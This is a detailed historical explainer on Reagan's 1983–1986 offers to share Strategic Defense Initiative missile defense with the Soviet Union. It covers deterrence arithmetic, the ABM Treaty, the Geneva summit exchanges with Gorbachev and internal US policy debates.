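# Reagan's offer to share strategic missile defense with the Soviet Union

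## Missile defense and why a shield can look like a threat

In a televised address on 23 March 1983, President Ronald Reagan said he wanted a defense that could destroy nuclear missiles before they reached the United States or its allies. This led to a research program called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed "Star Wars". Between 1983 and 1988 Reagan repeatedly offered to share the finished defense with the Soviet Union, whose missiles it was meant to stop. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, told Reagan at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 that he could not take the offer seriously. The United States never deployed SDI.

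Although a missile shield kills nobody, Moscow objected to one because of how the United States and the Soviet Union kept each other from attacking.

### Retaliation and the first strike

By the early 1980s each superpower had thousands of nuclear warheads that could reach the other, and almost no way to stop an attack. Both relied on deterrence. Reagan defined it in the March speech, reprinted in full in Reagan, Cooper and Abrahamson's *From the Archive*, as making sure that any would-be attacker "concludes that the risks to him outweigh any potential gains". The main risk was retaliation, the attack that a struck country can still launch with its surviving weapons. When both sides can retaliate, deterrence is mutual, and its most extreme form is called mutual assured destruction.

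Deterrence depends on the force that would remain after an attack, which may be much smaller than the original force. A first strike is a nuclear attack that aims to destroy the other side's weapons before they can be used. If one side could destroy enough of them, the other could not credibly threaten to retaliate. Both sides would know this, and in a crisis each might fear being struck first. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988), written at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US military, compares how badly a side would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it waited and was perhaps hit. Under the paper's definition, the situation is stable if neither superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first in a crisis.

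Estimates differed on how much of a nuclear force would survive a first strike. The Department of Defense estimated in 1985 that Soviet SS-18 missiles alone could destroy 80 percent of America's Minuteman missiles in their silos. But silos held only part of the American force. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions, reported in September 1985 that either side could still inflict devastating damage after absorbing a full first strike. It cited testimony from Robert Gates of the CIA that there was no realistic possibility of the Soviets threatening American missile submarines on patrol in the 1990s. OTA judged that Soviet forces could also survive, though with less redundancy.

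### A shield in numbers

In an invented example, two countries, A and B, have 5,000 warheads each. If either country fires all its warheads first and nothing stops them, it destroys 90 percent of the other's. A then builds a shield that can stop 400 warheads.

A shield that can stop 400 warheads gives A almost no protection against a full attack, because if B fires 5,000, 4,600 get through. But if A strikes first and B fires back with its remaining 500 warheads, the shield stops 400 of them and only 100 get through. The same shield that stops 8 percent of a full attack stops 80 percent of the retaliation. B's planners can see this from the arithmetic, whatever they believe about why A built the shield. If the shield could stop 500 warheads, A could strike first and expect no retaliation, although a full attack by B would still land 4,500 warheads on A.

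If B also has a 400-warhead shield, it stops 8 percent of A's first strike. Assuming destruction falls in proportion to the warheads stopped, the strike destroys 82.8 percent of B's force instead of 90 percent, and 860 warheads survive. A's shield stops 400 of those, so 460 get through.

| Who has a shield | Warheads landing on A if A strikes first | Warheads landing on A if B strikes first |
|---|---|---|
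| Neither | 500 | 5,000 |
| Only A | 100 | 4,600 |
| Both | 460 | 4,600 |
| Only B | 860 | 5,000 |

Sharing the shield removes most of the advantage it had added to A's first strike, but A still has the incentive to strike first that existed before either side had a shield. With no shields, A is hit by a tenth as many warheads if it strikes first as it would be if the other side did, and the ratio is the same with two equal shields.

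If both shields grow equally, the number of retaliatory warheads landing on A falls slowly. Each additional warhead that B's shield stops saves nine-tenths of a warhead for B's retaliation, while A's shield stops one more, so the number landing on A falls by only a tenth of a warhead. Two shields that could each stop 2,500 warheads would still let 250 through in retaliation. If only A had a shield, it could block retaliation entirely with the capacity to stop 500. B should therefore care most about whether it also has a shield, and how soon.

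The example's 90 percent is much too high for the real forces of 1985, given the submarines, and a small shield matters less when more of the force survives. The example also favors shared shields by assuming that a shield works equally well against a first strike and against retaliation. OTA doubted this, because an attacker can plan and coordinate a first strike, while retaliation would be "ragged", coming from whatever forces still worked, and so easier to stop. An attacker might also disable the other side's shield at the outset, which in the example would cut the 460 back to about 100.

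For such reasons OTA found danger even where both sides had defenses. Modest defenses around missile silos could be reassuring because they protect the means of retaliation, though defenses that protected only cities would be alarming. Near-perfect defenses on both sides would also be fairly stable. The danger lay in between, with shields that could save most silos or many cities, but not both. Each side might then see a chance of surviving "by striking first, and only by striking first". Getting from no defenses to very good ones could mean passing through this stage, which OTA thought might last many years.

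Analysts at RAND disagreed about how dangerous the transition to strategic defenses had to be. Kent and DeValk (1986), in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, thought the United States could make the transition without either side ever having a strong incentive to strike. They considered this less likely if the defenses were vulnerable, or if both sides kept deploying weapons that could destroy hardened targets and did not protect their own forces. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that both sides could have defenses able to handle accidental launches or an attack by a small nuclear power without destabilizing the balance. The first phase of the planned American deployment seemed to them to exceed that level.

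Some reject the idea that the two sides should stay vulnerable to each other. Peters (2026) argues in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, written for the Heritage Foundation, that mutual vulnerability cannot work among three nuclear peers because any two together could achieve first-strike superiority over the third. He wants the United States to build missile defenses and expand its offensive options.

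### What Reagan proposed

Reagan's objection to deterrence was largely moral. "Wouldn't it be better to save lives than to avenge them?" he asked in the March speech. He called on the scientists who had invented nuclear weapons to make them "impotent and obsolete", warned that the job might not be finished before the end of the century, and promised to keep the existing deterrent in the meantime. He first offered to share the technology a few days after the speech.

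Reagan acknowledged that defensive systems paired with offensive ones could be "viewed as fostering an aggressive policy". His officials saw this danger most clearly when they imagined the Soviets having the shield. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, said in 1983 that he could not imagine anything more destabilizing than the Soviets getting a thoroughly reliable missile defense first, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI)* (2018). Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, told an interviewer in March 1985 that either side could gain a first-strike capability by having both offense and defense.

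Two months later Reagan signed a secret directive on how officials should talk about the programme, the White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985). Its first theme was that the United States did not seek superiority. It also warned that Soviet defenses were increasingly able to counter American retaliation, especially after a Soviet first strike, which is the sum above with the countries swapped. (Officials were told, too, to stop questioning the morality of the existing deterrent.)

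The directive set two tests for any future defense. It had to be survivable, so that nobody would be tempted to attack it in a crisis, and "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding defense had to cost less than adding the missiles to overwhelm it, so that building more missiles would be pointless. These are sensible tests, but neither deals with B's worry in the example. B has most reason to fear a survivable, cheap shield that only A has. The directive did address this worry by stating the hope that the two countries would jointly manage a transition to greater reliance on defense.

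### What SDI studied

SDI was a research programme and had no settled design. "Frankly, I have no idea what the nature of such a defense might be," Reagan wrote in a 1984 letter that the museum quotes. Two study teams worked through 1983, and the Defense Department set up SDI in January 1984 to find out what was technically feasible, aiming to decide in the early 1990s whether to develop systems. The Department of Defense's *Report to Congress on SDI 1986* (1986) divides the research into five areas: two on weapons, and one each on sensors and tracking, battle management, and the survivability and destructive power of the equipment.

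Much of this work predated the programme. Henry Cooper and James Abrahamson, who had both directed it, wrote in 1993 that the programme began by taking over about $1.8 billion of research money from other parts of the government, of which only $50 million was for new projects.

A long-range missile climbs under power for its first few minutes, then releases its warheads, which coast through space and finally fall back through the atmosphere. Planners wanted a layered defense with a chance to intercept at every stage. The early stages were attractive because one hit on a rising missile destroys all its warheads at once. The candidate weapons fell into two families:

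- *Directed-energy weapons* would send a beam. A programme document in the Reagan Library (2025) lists lasers in space, lasers on the ground, particle beams in space and devices driven by nuclear explosions. A 1984 background paper from OTA describes ground lasers that would use mirrors in space, and X-ray lasers that would draw their energy from a nuclear bomb.
- *Kinetic-energy weapons* would destroy a missile or warhead by running into it. They included self-propelled interceptors and fired projectiles, and the programme later concentrated on small interceptors in orbit called "Brilliant Pebbles".

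The SDI organization had orders to emphasize non-nuclear weapons, while the Department of Energy studied nuclear-driven weapons separately, partly as a hedge against Soviet work. OTA knew of no physical law that ruled out a layered system of this kind, but it did not think any defense could protect all or nearly all American cities from a Soviet arsenal that was free to grow. An imperfect defense was therefore more likely, at least without deep cuts in missiles. OTA also noted that some of these technologies might help attack satellites, aircraft or the other side's defenses, which gave a rival another reason to worry about them.

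### What the ABM Treaty allowed

The two countries had already agreed to deal with this problem by having almost no missile defenses. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972 (full text online at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). Article I banned a nationwide defense. Article III allowed two local sites, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos, each with at most 100 interceptors. A 1974 protocol cut the two sites to one. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, while the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and shut its system down in 1976.

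In this example, the treaty's limit would leave B able to retaliate. A shield of 100 interceptors, each stopping one warhead, would still let 400 of B's 500 surviving warheads through.

Article V of the ABM Treaty mattered most for SDI. It banned developing, testing or deploying systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land, but allowed laboratory research. In the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), hosted by FAS, the two sides agreed to discuss specific limits if systems based on "other physical principles" appeared. From 1985 the Reagan administration argued internally over "narrow" and "broad" readings of the treaty, as the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, National Security Policy, 1985–1988* documents. OTA concluded that most advanced defenses could not go beyond research under the treaty.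 Deploying one would require an amendment or withdrawal. Article XV let a party withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. The United States eventually did so, and the treaty ceased to be in force on 13 June 2002, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

In Article IX of the ABM Treaty, each party undertook not to transfer the systems the treaty limited, or their components, "to other States", and an agreed statement extends this to technical descriptions and blueprints. OTA explained the purpose as keeping the two powers from using their allies to get around the limits, but the wording makes no exception for the treaty partner. Article I would also have barred the Soviet Union from deploying an American-designed shield over its whole territory. Sharing a nationwide defense therefore needed a new legal arrangement as well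 as new technology.

### What a promise to share involves

"Sharing" could mean sharing the technology or sharing the benefits. Sharing the technology means handing over the designs, components or know-how needed to build the defense. Sharing the benefits means giving the other side the protection, or the gain in security, but not necessarily the designs. For instance, the owner might extend its own shield over the other country, or use the shield as a reason to agree on deep cuts in missiles.

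Sharing missile defense technology would help the receiver more than sharing only its benefits, but it would also be more dangerous for the giver. OTA pointed out that an adversary with the plans or devices could study them for weak points and learn to defeat the American version. If the United States transferred the underlying capability instead, it would give up the lead that had let it build the defense first, and much of that capability had other military uses. Sharing only the benefits avoids these risks, but it leaves the receiver dependent on the owner, who could withdraw the protection in a crisis.

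OTA also considered a less demanding form of reassurance. If the Soviets could be persuaded that American policy would never permit a first strike, a one-sided American shield ought to add to stability. Here too, Moscow would have to rely on what Washington says about its future conduct.

The offer faces a commitment problem, meaning that it is hard to believe a promise that its maker will later have reason to break, though the promise may be sincere when made. In the example, A says during the research years that it will share the shield. A gives up nothing by promising then, and the promise may keep B from building more missiles. Once the shield works, A would face 460 warheads in retaliation for a first strike if it shared the shield, and 100 if it did not. B can work this out years in advance, and has to decide about its own missiles before it finds out what A will do.

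## The first offers, from the 1983 announcement to the Geneva summit of 1985

Reagan did not offer to share the defense in his address of 23 March 1983 or at a news conference two days later. At the news conference, a reporter told him that the Soviets thought he was speeding up the arms race (Reagan Library 1983). Reagan replied that they might be looking at America "in a kind of a mirror image". He guessed that scientists might succeed in 20 years or so, and that whoever was president then could ask why the two sides should not dispose of all their nuclear weapons.

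Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader from 1982 to 1984, answered the speech in an interview that *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, printed on 27 March. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Andropov said the United States wanted missile defense so that it could strike first and leave Soviet forces unable to strike back. He added that the ABM Treaty had linked offensive and defensive weapons inseparably, and that Moscow would not allow American superiority. Arthur Hartman, the American ambassador, thought the tone was the sharpest from a top Soviet leader in some time. He attributed it partly to irritation at an earlier speech in Orlando, in which Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". Reagan first raised the idea of sharing missile defense two days after the interview appeared, so Andropov was not turning down an offer to share.

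On 29 March reporters asked Reagan whether antimissile weapons in space would be destabilizing. He said that if such a defense were ever found, the president of the day would have several choices (Reagan Library transcript, 1983). That president "could offer to give that same defensive weapon to them", to prove that nobody needed missiles any more, or could keep the defense and propose that both sides scrap all their missiles. Reagan did not say that he preferred sharing.

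A reporter objected that the Soviets would not stand by during the years of development. Reagan answered that they seemed to be doing the same research. Another reporter asked whether the United States might share its research data now, in some kind of joint venture, to keep tensions down. "I have to tell you, I haven't given that any thought," Reagan said, though he called it something to look at.

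### The debate with Mondale

By the presidential debate of 21 October 1984, the possibility had become an offer. Marvin Kalb of NBC News recalled that Reagan had promised to share the technology when he first proposed the defense, and asked whether anyone could take seriously the idea of giving America's best technology to its main adversary. Reagan did not correct him and replied, "Why not?", according to the transcript from the University of Virginia's Miller Center. He imagined telling the Soviets, "Look, here's what we can do. We'll even give it to you." Then he would ask them to sit down and get rid of nuclear weapons once and for all.

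Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate and a former vice president, called sharing "a total non-starter". He said the United States had for years restricted exports of high technology because the Soviets were behind, and a missile defense would use its most advanced computers and engineering, the kind of technology the Soviets were already trying to steal. Mondale also opposed the program itself. He thought a defense that stopped every missile would be fine in theory, but said the Pentagon's own research director had named eight problems to solve first, each harder than building the atomic bomb. Meanwhile, he said, the Soviets would respond in kind, as they always did.

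In his rebuttal, Reagan said he would first show the Soviets that the defense worked. If they then agreed to join in getting rid of all nuclear weapons, he would tell them "we'll give you this one", so that each side would be safe if the other cheated. The Soviets would now receive the defense in return for agreeing to disarm, whereas in his first answer the gift had sounded like a way to open the talks.

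Henry Trewhitt of the *Baltimore Sun* thought this might let a country that had just demonstrated a working shield dictate terms. Reagan's full reply is in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. He said he had not "round tabled" the idea with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but it seemed a logical step toward his "ultimate dream", the elimination of nuclear weapons. He also said he was not going to give the Soviets "something that could turn around and be used against us".

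That assurance negated much of the offer. Giving an adversary a working copy of the defense would have been risky, so it is hard to see what Reagan could have shared on those terms, at least before both sides had disarmed.

The debate also showed that the offer might not outlast Reagan. Mondale told a national audience that he would not let the Soviets have the technology at all, and although he lost the election, a later president might agree with him. Reagan's second term would end in January 1989, and in March 1985 he agreed with *Newsweek* interviewers that the work could take 20 or 30 years, though he hoped for sudden breakthroughs (Reagan Library, 1985).

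### Two interviews before Geneva

Reagan made the offer more definite in the weeks before he met Gorbachev. On 29 October 1985 a BBC interviewer suggested that he would surely not offer the Soviets the system "off the shelf". Reagan again answered, "Why not?", according to a transcript from the Reagan Library (1985). Asked if the United States would share its technology with the Soviet Union, provided both sides reduced their arms, he said, "That's right." At Geneva he hoped to negotiate an agreement that would bind the two countries to share the system worldwide, "for whenever that weapon happens". Unlike his own promise, such an agreement would have bound his successors.

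Two days later, Soviet journalists interviewed Reagan and raised Andropov's objection that a country with a shield would be able to strike first. Reagan granted that a country which combined a shield with its own nuclear missiles "might be more likely to dare a first strike". But he said, according to another Reagan Library (1985) transcript, that the United States would not deploy the defense until it had eliminated its offensive missiles, and that it would make the system available to other countries on the same terms. On the BBC, his condition had been only a reduction in offensive weapons.

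If both sides had eliminated their missiles first, the shield could not have helped either of them carry out a first strike. The promise to eliminate missiles first would therefore have protected the Soviet Union more than the promise to share. Sharing would have mattered later, if somebody rebuilt their missiles. Reagan often compared the shield to a gas mask, since countries had agreed after the First World War not to use poison gas but had kept their masks. He argued that everybody knew how to make nuclear weapons and that a "madman" might do so in secret. A former superpower could do so too, and it would have had much more to gain from cheating if it alone had a shield.

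Reagan told the journalists that before deploying the defense he would sit down with the other nuclear powers and "see if we cannot come to an agreement" that tied deployment to disarmament. He did not say what the United States would do with it once it was finished if they could not agree.

### Geneva, 19 November 1985

Reagan and Gorbachev first met in Geneva on 19 and 20 November 1985, more than six years after the previous American-Soviet summit. The American records, collected in the Reagan Library's *Geneva Meeting Memoranda of Conversation* (2026), are summaries that interpreters and officials wrote mostly in their own words. The records show Reagan raising the offer himself in nearly every session on arms.

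Reagan began making the offer at Geneva in the first full meeting, on the morning of November 19, 1985. He said neither side knew whether a defense was possible, but if one or both found one, they should sit down and "make it available to everyone" so that nobody would have to fear a nuclear strike.

Gorbachev did not address sharing in his reply that afternoon. He said scientists thought any shield could be pierced, so it made sense only against a retaliatory strike. He reminded Reagan that Weinberger had said it would be bad for the Soviets to have such a defense first, and asked how it could then be good for the Americans to have it. If the United States went ahead, he said, there would be no cuts in offensive weapons, and the Soviet Union would build up "in order to smash your shield", with something simpler and more effective than a copy of SDI. He added that both countries would have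 enough missiles to deter Reagan's madman for a long time.

Gorbachev then asked whether developing SDI weapons amounted to militarizing space. Reagan said no, and described the offer more precisely than he had before. If the technology was developed, it should be shared, and "Neither side should deploy until the other did", while both reduced their offensive weapons so that neither gained a first-strike advantage. Taken literally, this would prevent either side from ever deploying, so Reagan presumably meant that they should deploy together. That would have met B's main worry in the example, a shield on one side only. It would also have let Moscow block an American deployment by refusing to deploy its own. Reagan did not say whether he intended this.

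The two leaders then walked to a pool house and talked by the fire with only their interpreters. Reagan handed over papers as a possible starting point for instructions to the arms negotiators. Gorbachev liked the proposed 50 percent cut in strategic weapons but insisted on linking it to a halt in space weapons, as the two foreign ministers had agreed in January. He also asked what Reagan meant by research, since he knew the White House had a narrow and a broad reading of the ABM Treaty. Reagan said testing would be necessary to know that a defense worked. He thought an agreement that no country would have a monopoly on such a defense could solve the problem.

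Gorbachev pointed out that the Soviet Union had publicly promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and that the Americans did not believe it. Reagan broke in to say that the two of them might not always be there. Gorbachev asked why, in that case, Moscow should believe Reagan's statement about sharing. Reagan said that the negotiators could write down that neither government would keep a monopoly on defensive weapons, and that he and Gorbachev would sign it.

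Reagan's interruption was a fair comment on the Soviet promise, but it applied even more to his own. The Soviet promise not to use nuclear weapons first could be kept from the day it was made, while Reagan's promise to share a defense could not be kept until the defense worked, probably under a president who had had no part in making it. A signed agreement was an obvious remedy, but neither man discussed what would hold a future government to one, and even the ABM Treaty let either party withdraw.

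Under the offer, whichever country produced a shield first would make it available to all, so the Soviet Union would also have had to share any success of its own. Gorbachev rejected this, saying that a country dragged into a race over defenses would look for any way to counter them, including more missiles, and that it would make no sense for the Soviet Union to help the Americans develop a strategic defense.

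### Open laboratories and the worst case

American negotiators had meanwhile proposed that each country open its laboratories to the other's experts. The experts would see what the other side was working on but would not receive it. Unlike sharing the defense, which would have to wait decades for a working system, the visits could start at once.

In the pool house, Gorbachev tried to use the idea of open laboratories to secure a ban on space weapons. He suggested that the two leaders announce that both countries would refrain from researching, developing, testing and deploying such weapons, and said open laboratories would help verify this. Reagan asked whether Soviet laboratories would then be open to American experts. Gorbachev said yes, provided the visits served to verify the ban.

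They returned to the question the next morning, in the longest argument of the summit. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* covers it with extracts from later memoirs. Reagan said that Soviet scientists could visit American laboratories to see whether the United States was building destructive weapons or a shield. Gorbachev again wanted the ban first. He said the Soviet Union would verify an end to nuclear tests but not their continuation, and a ban on space weapons but not their development.

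Visits might have eased one Soviet fear. Gorbachev said weapons built to hit missiles in space might also be able to strike the earth, and that the Soviet Union could never be sure. Inspectors could at least have looked for signs of this, although he also expected researchers to find things they had not set out to find. But visits could not have eased the fear Andropov had expressed in 1983, because even a weapon that destroyed only missiles could destroy Soviet missiles launched in retaliation.

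Gorbachev said he suspected the Americans of believing that they were ahead in the technology for space systems, including information handling, and that this could bring them military superiority. They might even think they could acquire the ability to strike first, or in some circumstances use it. The Soviet Union "needed to consider worst cases in developing its policies", in the words of the American note-taker. To support his suspicion, Gorbachev cited the American claim that the Soviets led in space research. If the Americans believed that, he argued, they should want to stop the race now, while they were behind. He also passed on a Soviet scientist's theory that the real purpose of SDI was to generate between 600 billion and a trillion dollars of military spending. Reagan said the scientist was dealing in fantasy.

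Gorbachev asked with some emotion why Reagan would not believe him when he said the Soviet Union would never attack, then repeated the question and interrupted Reagan's answer. Reagan said that nobody could ask the American people to rely on his personal faith instead of a sound defense. Gorbachev then questioned whether Reagan was sincere about sharing SDI research, since the United States did not share its most advanced technology even with its allies. Mondale had earlier made a similar point, citing the restrictions on exports as a reason not to share missile defense with the Soviet Union.

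By the end of the morning Reagan had weakened his offer. Both sides would halve their offensive arms and do research, then "sit down and decide if deployment was desirable", and the United States would share its findings. "Was that not a fair deal?" he asked. Gorbachev asked Reagan not to treat the Soviets as "simple people". That afternoon Reagan read out a proposed joint statement on the arms talks, which covered the 50 percent cuts, medium-range missiles and verification but did not mention sharing or open laboratories.

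### How much the offer specified

The table sets out each version as Reagan stated it.

| Occasion | What would be shared | When | Condition | Who would be bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporters, 29 March 1983 | The defensive weapon | Once found and developed | None stated | Nobody; a later president could choose |
| Debate, 21 October 1984 | The weapon, after a demonstration | Once it worked | Soviet agreement to get rid of nuclear weapons | Nobody |
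| BBC, 29 October 1985 | The system and its technology | Once it worked | Reductions in offensive weapons | Both countries, by a future agreement |
| Soviet journalists, 31 October 1985 | The system | Once it worked, with no American deployment until the missiles had gone | Elimination of offensive missiles | The United States, on Reagan's word, until the nuclear powers agreed terms |
| Geneva, afternoon meeting, 19 November 1985 | The technology | Before either side deployed alone | Lower offensive weapons | Both sides, with no text |
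| Geneva, pool house, 19 November 1985 | Research results and any finished shield | When either country had a shield | None stated | Both governments, by a signed agreement |
| Geneva, morning meeting, 20 November 1985 | Research, findings and any workable system | After research, with deployment still to be decided | 50 percent cuts alongside the research | Whoever succeeded first, with no text |

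Reagan's versions of the offer had little in common beyond the principle that no country should have a monopoly. He variously offered to share the finished weapon, the technology, and the results of research. A finished interceptor might protect a country that could not build its own, but research results would help only a country with the industry to use them. He never said whether the Soviets would get the designs, who would pay, or how anyone would maintain the system.

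He was also unclear about who would receive it. At different times he promised it to the Soviet Union, to "everyone involved in nuclear weapons" and to all the world. In the pool house he said that the defenses would be "shared by all", and shortly afterwards named the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi as the kind of person who would happily drop a nuclear weapon on the White House. Sharing the defenses with Gaddafi would have made him harder to deter.

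### Whether Reagan meant it

The best evidence that Reagan was sincere is that he kept making the offer in private, with no audience to impress. At the pool house, with only the interpreters present, he brought up sharing first, and he returned to it after Gorbachev had made clear that he disliked the whole program. The offer also fits what Reagan said about nuclear weapons for years. He told reporters in March 1983 that a future of missiles aimed at each other was "unthinkable", and he told Gorbachev that there was "something uncivilized" about a policy that made civilians targets. At Geneva he said that the United States was prepared to go down to zero.

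He also seems to have thought that history had shown America's good intentions. He told Gorbachev that after 1945 the United States had been the only country with nuclear weapons and could have imposed its will at little risk, but had instead offered in 1946 to place them under international control. If he saw this as proof, he may have thought that a promise to share needed little further assurance. Gorbachev saw the same years as a time when the United States had four times as many strategic missiles and bombers as the Soviet Union, which had been forced to catch up.

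George Shultz, the Secretary of State, wrote in his memoir that Reagan spoke at Geneva with such passion about defending people from missiles that the room fell silent, until Gorbachev said, "I can see that you really mean what you say." The American note-taker did not record that sentence, but did record Gorbachev calling Reagan's arguments emotional and part of "one man's dream", and doubting that Reagan would share the defense. Both accounts may be right, because Shultz was describing Reagan's belief in missile defense, and Reagan could have believed in it strongly without having thought hard about sharing it.

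Others saw the offer as little more than public relations. After the 1984 debate, Time's *The two candidates evade more issues than they elucidate* described Reagan's promise of a demonstration as a "throwaway line" and a disturbing hint of his inclinations. In Time's *An Interview with Mikhail Gorbachev*, Gorbachev called SDI's promise of invulnerability "sheer fantasy". At Geneva he said that describing the weapons as a shield was "only packaging", and asked for "substance not propaganda". He had some reason to suspect propaganda, because Reagan had just warned him that if the talks failed, the Americans would say that Soviet suspicion of a harmless defense had prevented both sides from halving their arsenals, and that the public would find this hard to understand. The offer to share made it much easier for the Americans to blame the Soviets in this way.

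But a politician can sincerely make an offer that also benefits him, and nothing Reagan said in these years suggests that he didn't mean it. Still, the offer looks more like a personal conviction than a government policy. Nineteen months after first mentioning the idea, he had not discussed it properly with the Joint Chiefs, and at the summit itself he was still changing its terms from one day to the next. Moscow had to judge how likely the United States was to share, and Reagan's sincerity was only part of the evidence.

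Reagan came home thinking he had made progress. In a speech to Congress, which the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media reproduces in part, he said that he had described the open laboratories proposal to Gorbachev and that Soviet experts could see "firsthand that SDI does not involve offensive weapons". The next day he told an interviewer that making the research available should "answer their fears and concerns" about militarizing space, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Sees Hope on Arms Control*. A senior official told reporters it was "potentially significant" that Gorbachev had signed a joint statement without adding a dissenting paragraph about space defense.

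## The treaty offer of July 1986

In January 1986, two months after Geneva, Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the year 2000 and banning space weapons. Weinberger thought the plan was largely propaganda, but Reagan liked its goal, according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016). On 3 February Reagan discussed the proposal with the National Security Planning Group (NSPG), a cabinet-level group that advised him on SDI and arms control. He told the group that the United States would not give up SDI, and reminded them of the principle that it would share the defense when it deployed it.

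By June Moscow had made a narrower offer. It would accept 50 percent cuts in strategic weapons if the two sides agreed on what research the ABM Treaty allowed and the United States then kept to the treaty for 15 to 20 years. John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, considered this unacceptable. His notes for a National Security Planning Group meeting on 6 June, in the Office of the Historian's *Talking Points Prepared in the National Security Council*, list five things that a new American position should achieve. The last was to "figure out a way to share the benefits" with the Soviets, an idea Reagan had first raised more than three years earlier.

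Poindexter also told the meeting that the United States could not finish the defense in Reagan's term. That left about two years to establish SDI firmly enough to outlast the administration. According to Weinberger's record of the meeting, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* (1986), Poindexter hoped to "bind the next Administration and future Congresses" to strategic defense, but he said nothing comparable about binding them to share it.

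### Two meetings in June

At the 6 June meeting, Reagan said he would never make SDI a bargaining chip. But he said his advisers should think of anything they could offer to show that the United States did not want a first-strike capability. He suggested inviting the Soviets to watch tests, then telling them that deployment depended on the total and verifiable elimination of nuclear weapons. Once the defense worked, the United States would make it available to them and to the world. By then the superpowers' missiles would be gone, and the defense would guard against missiles a third country might build.

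The group met again on 12 June for 45 minutes. Weinberger proposed reducing ballistic missiles to zero, in phases matched to the deployment of SDI, according to the minutes in the National Security Council's *National Security Planning Group Meeting* (1986). The proposal covered the fast missiles that SDI aimed to stop, but not bombers or cruise missiles, which fly like aircraft.

The idea came from Fred Ikle, Weinberger's under secretary for policy. Before the meeting, in his *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy (Ikle)* (1986), he advised Weinberger to gain time to prevent a bad proposal, such as one that locked the United States further into the ABM Treaty. He thought that arms control could either help or hinder SDI, and that a proposal to eliminate missiles over perhaps 15 years could help. Few others in Washington took the idea seriously. Donald Gregg, an adviser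 to Vice President George Bush, called it "far-fetched" in his *Memorandum From the Vice President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Gregg)*. He added that Paul Nitze, the administration's veteran arms control adviser, thought it ridiculous, and that Shultz had let it pass in the hope of drawing the Defense Department toward something more sensible.

Reagan took it up at once. He told the group that the United States did not want a first-strike capability, "but the Soviets probably will not believe us". He thought the moment was right anyway, because the Soviet economy was in trouble and the Chernobyl accident that April had changed how Gorbachev saw the dangers of nuclear war. He then proposed a sequence: research within the ABM Treaty, tests that the other side could witness, no deployment until both sides had eliminated their ballistic missiles, and an agreement to share SDI with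 the world.

James Baker, the Treasury secretary, asked whether the United States would agree to share the defense before giving up ballistic missiles. If sharing came first, the Soviet Union would receive the defense while it still had thousands of warheads to fire at the American system, but if it came last, the Soviet Union would have to scrap its main weapons in return for something it had not yet received. Weinberger said he too saw a timing problem. Reagan replied that the two sides would have to negotiate when to deploy the defense and how to link deployment to the elimination of missiles. The minutes contain no direct answer to Baker.

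After the meeting, Poindexter circulated guidance in Reagan's name, which a State Department editorial note reproduces. Under this guidance, neither side would deploy missile defenses until both had agreed on reductions in ballistic missiles, and deployment would then proceed in step with the reductions. But each side would share its system as soon as witnessed tests had shown that it worked, so the Soviet Union could have received a working American defense while it still had most of its missiles.

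Reagan's guidance also explained the offer by saying that the Soviets opposed SDI "because they genuinely believe that we seek a first-strike advantage". Ikle had told Weinberger nearly the opposite, arguing that Soviet experts knew the United States could not deploy for many years and that Moscow needed little reassurance. He saw its interest in limits as a ploy to hold SDI back while the Soviets built a defense of their own. If the Soviet fear was real, the letter to Gorbachev had to make American restraint believable, but if Ikle was right, it only had to avoid restricting the United States.

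Shultz had a different aim from the others, telling Reagan on 13 June that the key aim was "how to lock in SDI" for later administrations. He thought the United States could safely promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for five or six years, since it would not be ready to decide on deployment before then. He also thought the promise could be matched to missile cuts over the same period. Reagan said this sounded like his own idea, and that a treaty would lock SDI in.

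### Weinberger's objection

The sharing offer changed in the weeks that followed, as Reagan later described in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 250*, a presidential order of November 1986. He had at first wanted only to turn the offer into a concrete proposal. Weinberger then pointed out that "it made little sense" to promise the benefits of the defense to a Soviet Union that insisted on keeping large numbers of ballistic missiles, because those missiles would be used to try to defeat it. Reagan's advisers studied the point and agreed that the proposal should call for a plan to eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles.

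Weinberger had a good case. A country that held both the shield and the missiles could look for the shield's weaknesses and aim at them. Sharing would also have weakened deterrence for as long as the Soviets kept the means to strike. In the example of countries A and B, when only A has a 400-warhead shield and B strikes first, 860 of A's warheads survive and land on B. If A has shared the shield, B stops 400 of them and only 460 land. Sharing would have cut American retaliation by almost half.

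Reagan simplified the history in this account, which he wrote just after Reykjavik, when he was defending the elimination of ballistic missiles to his own government. He had told Soviet journalists in October 1985 that elimination would precede deployment. Weinberger made elimination a condition of sharing as well.

Weinberger's condition made sharing much safer for the United States but less valuable to the Soviet Union, because once both sides had scrapped their missiles, the defense would protect only against cheating or a third country. It also required the Soviets to give up a military strength. Reagan acknowledged in the directive that ballistic missile warheads were "an area of Soviet advantage", and Shultz had said on 6 June that building large numbers of land-based missiles was the one military thing the Soviets were really good at.

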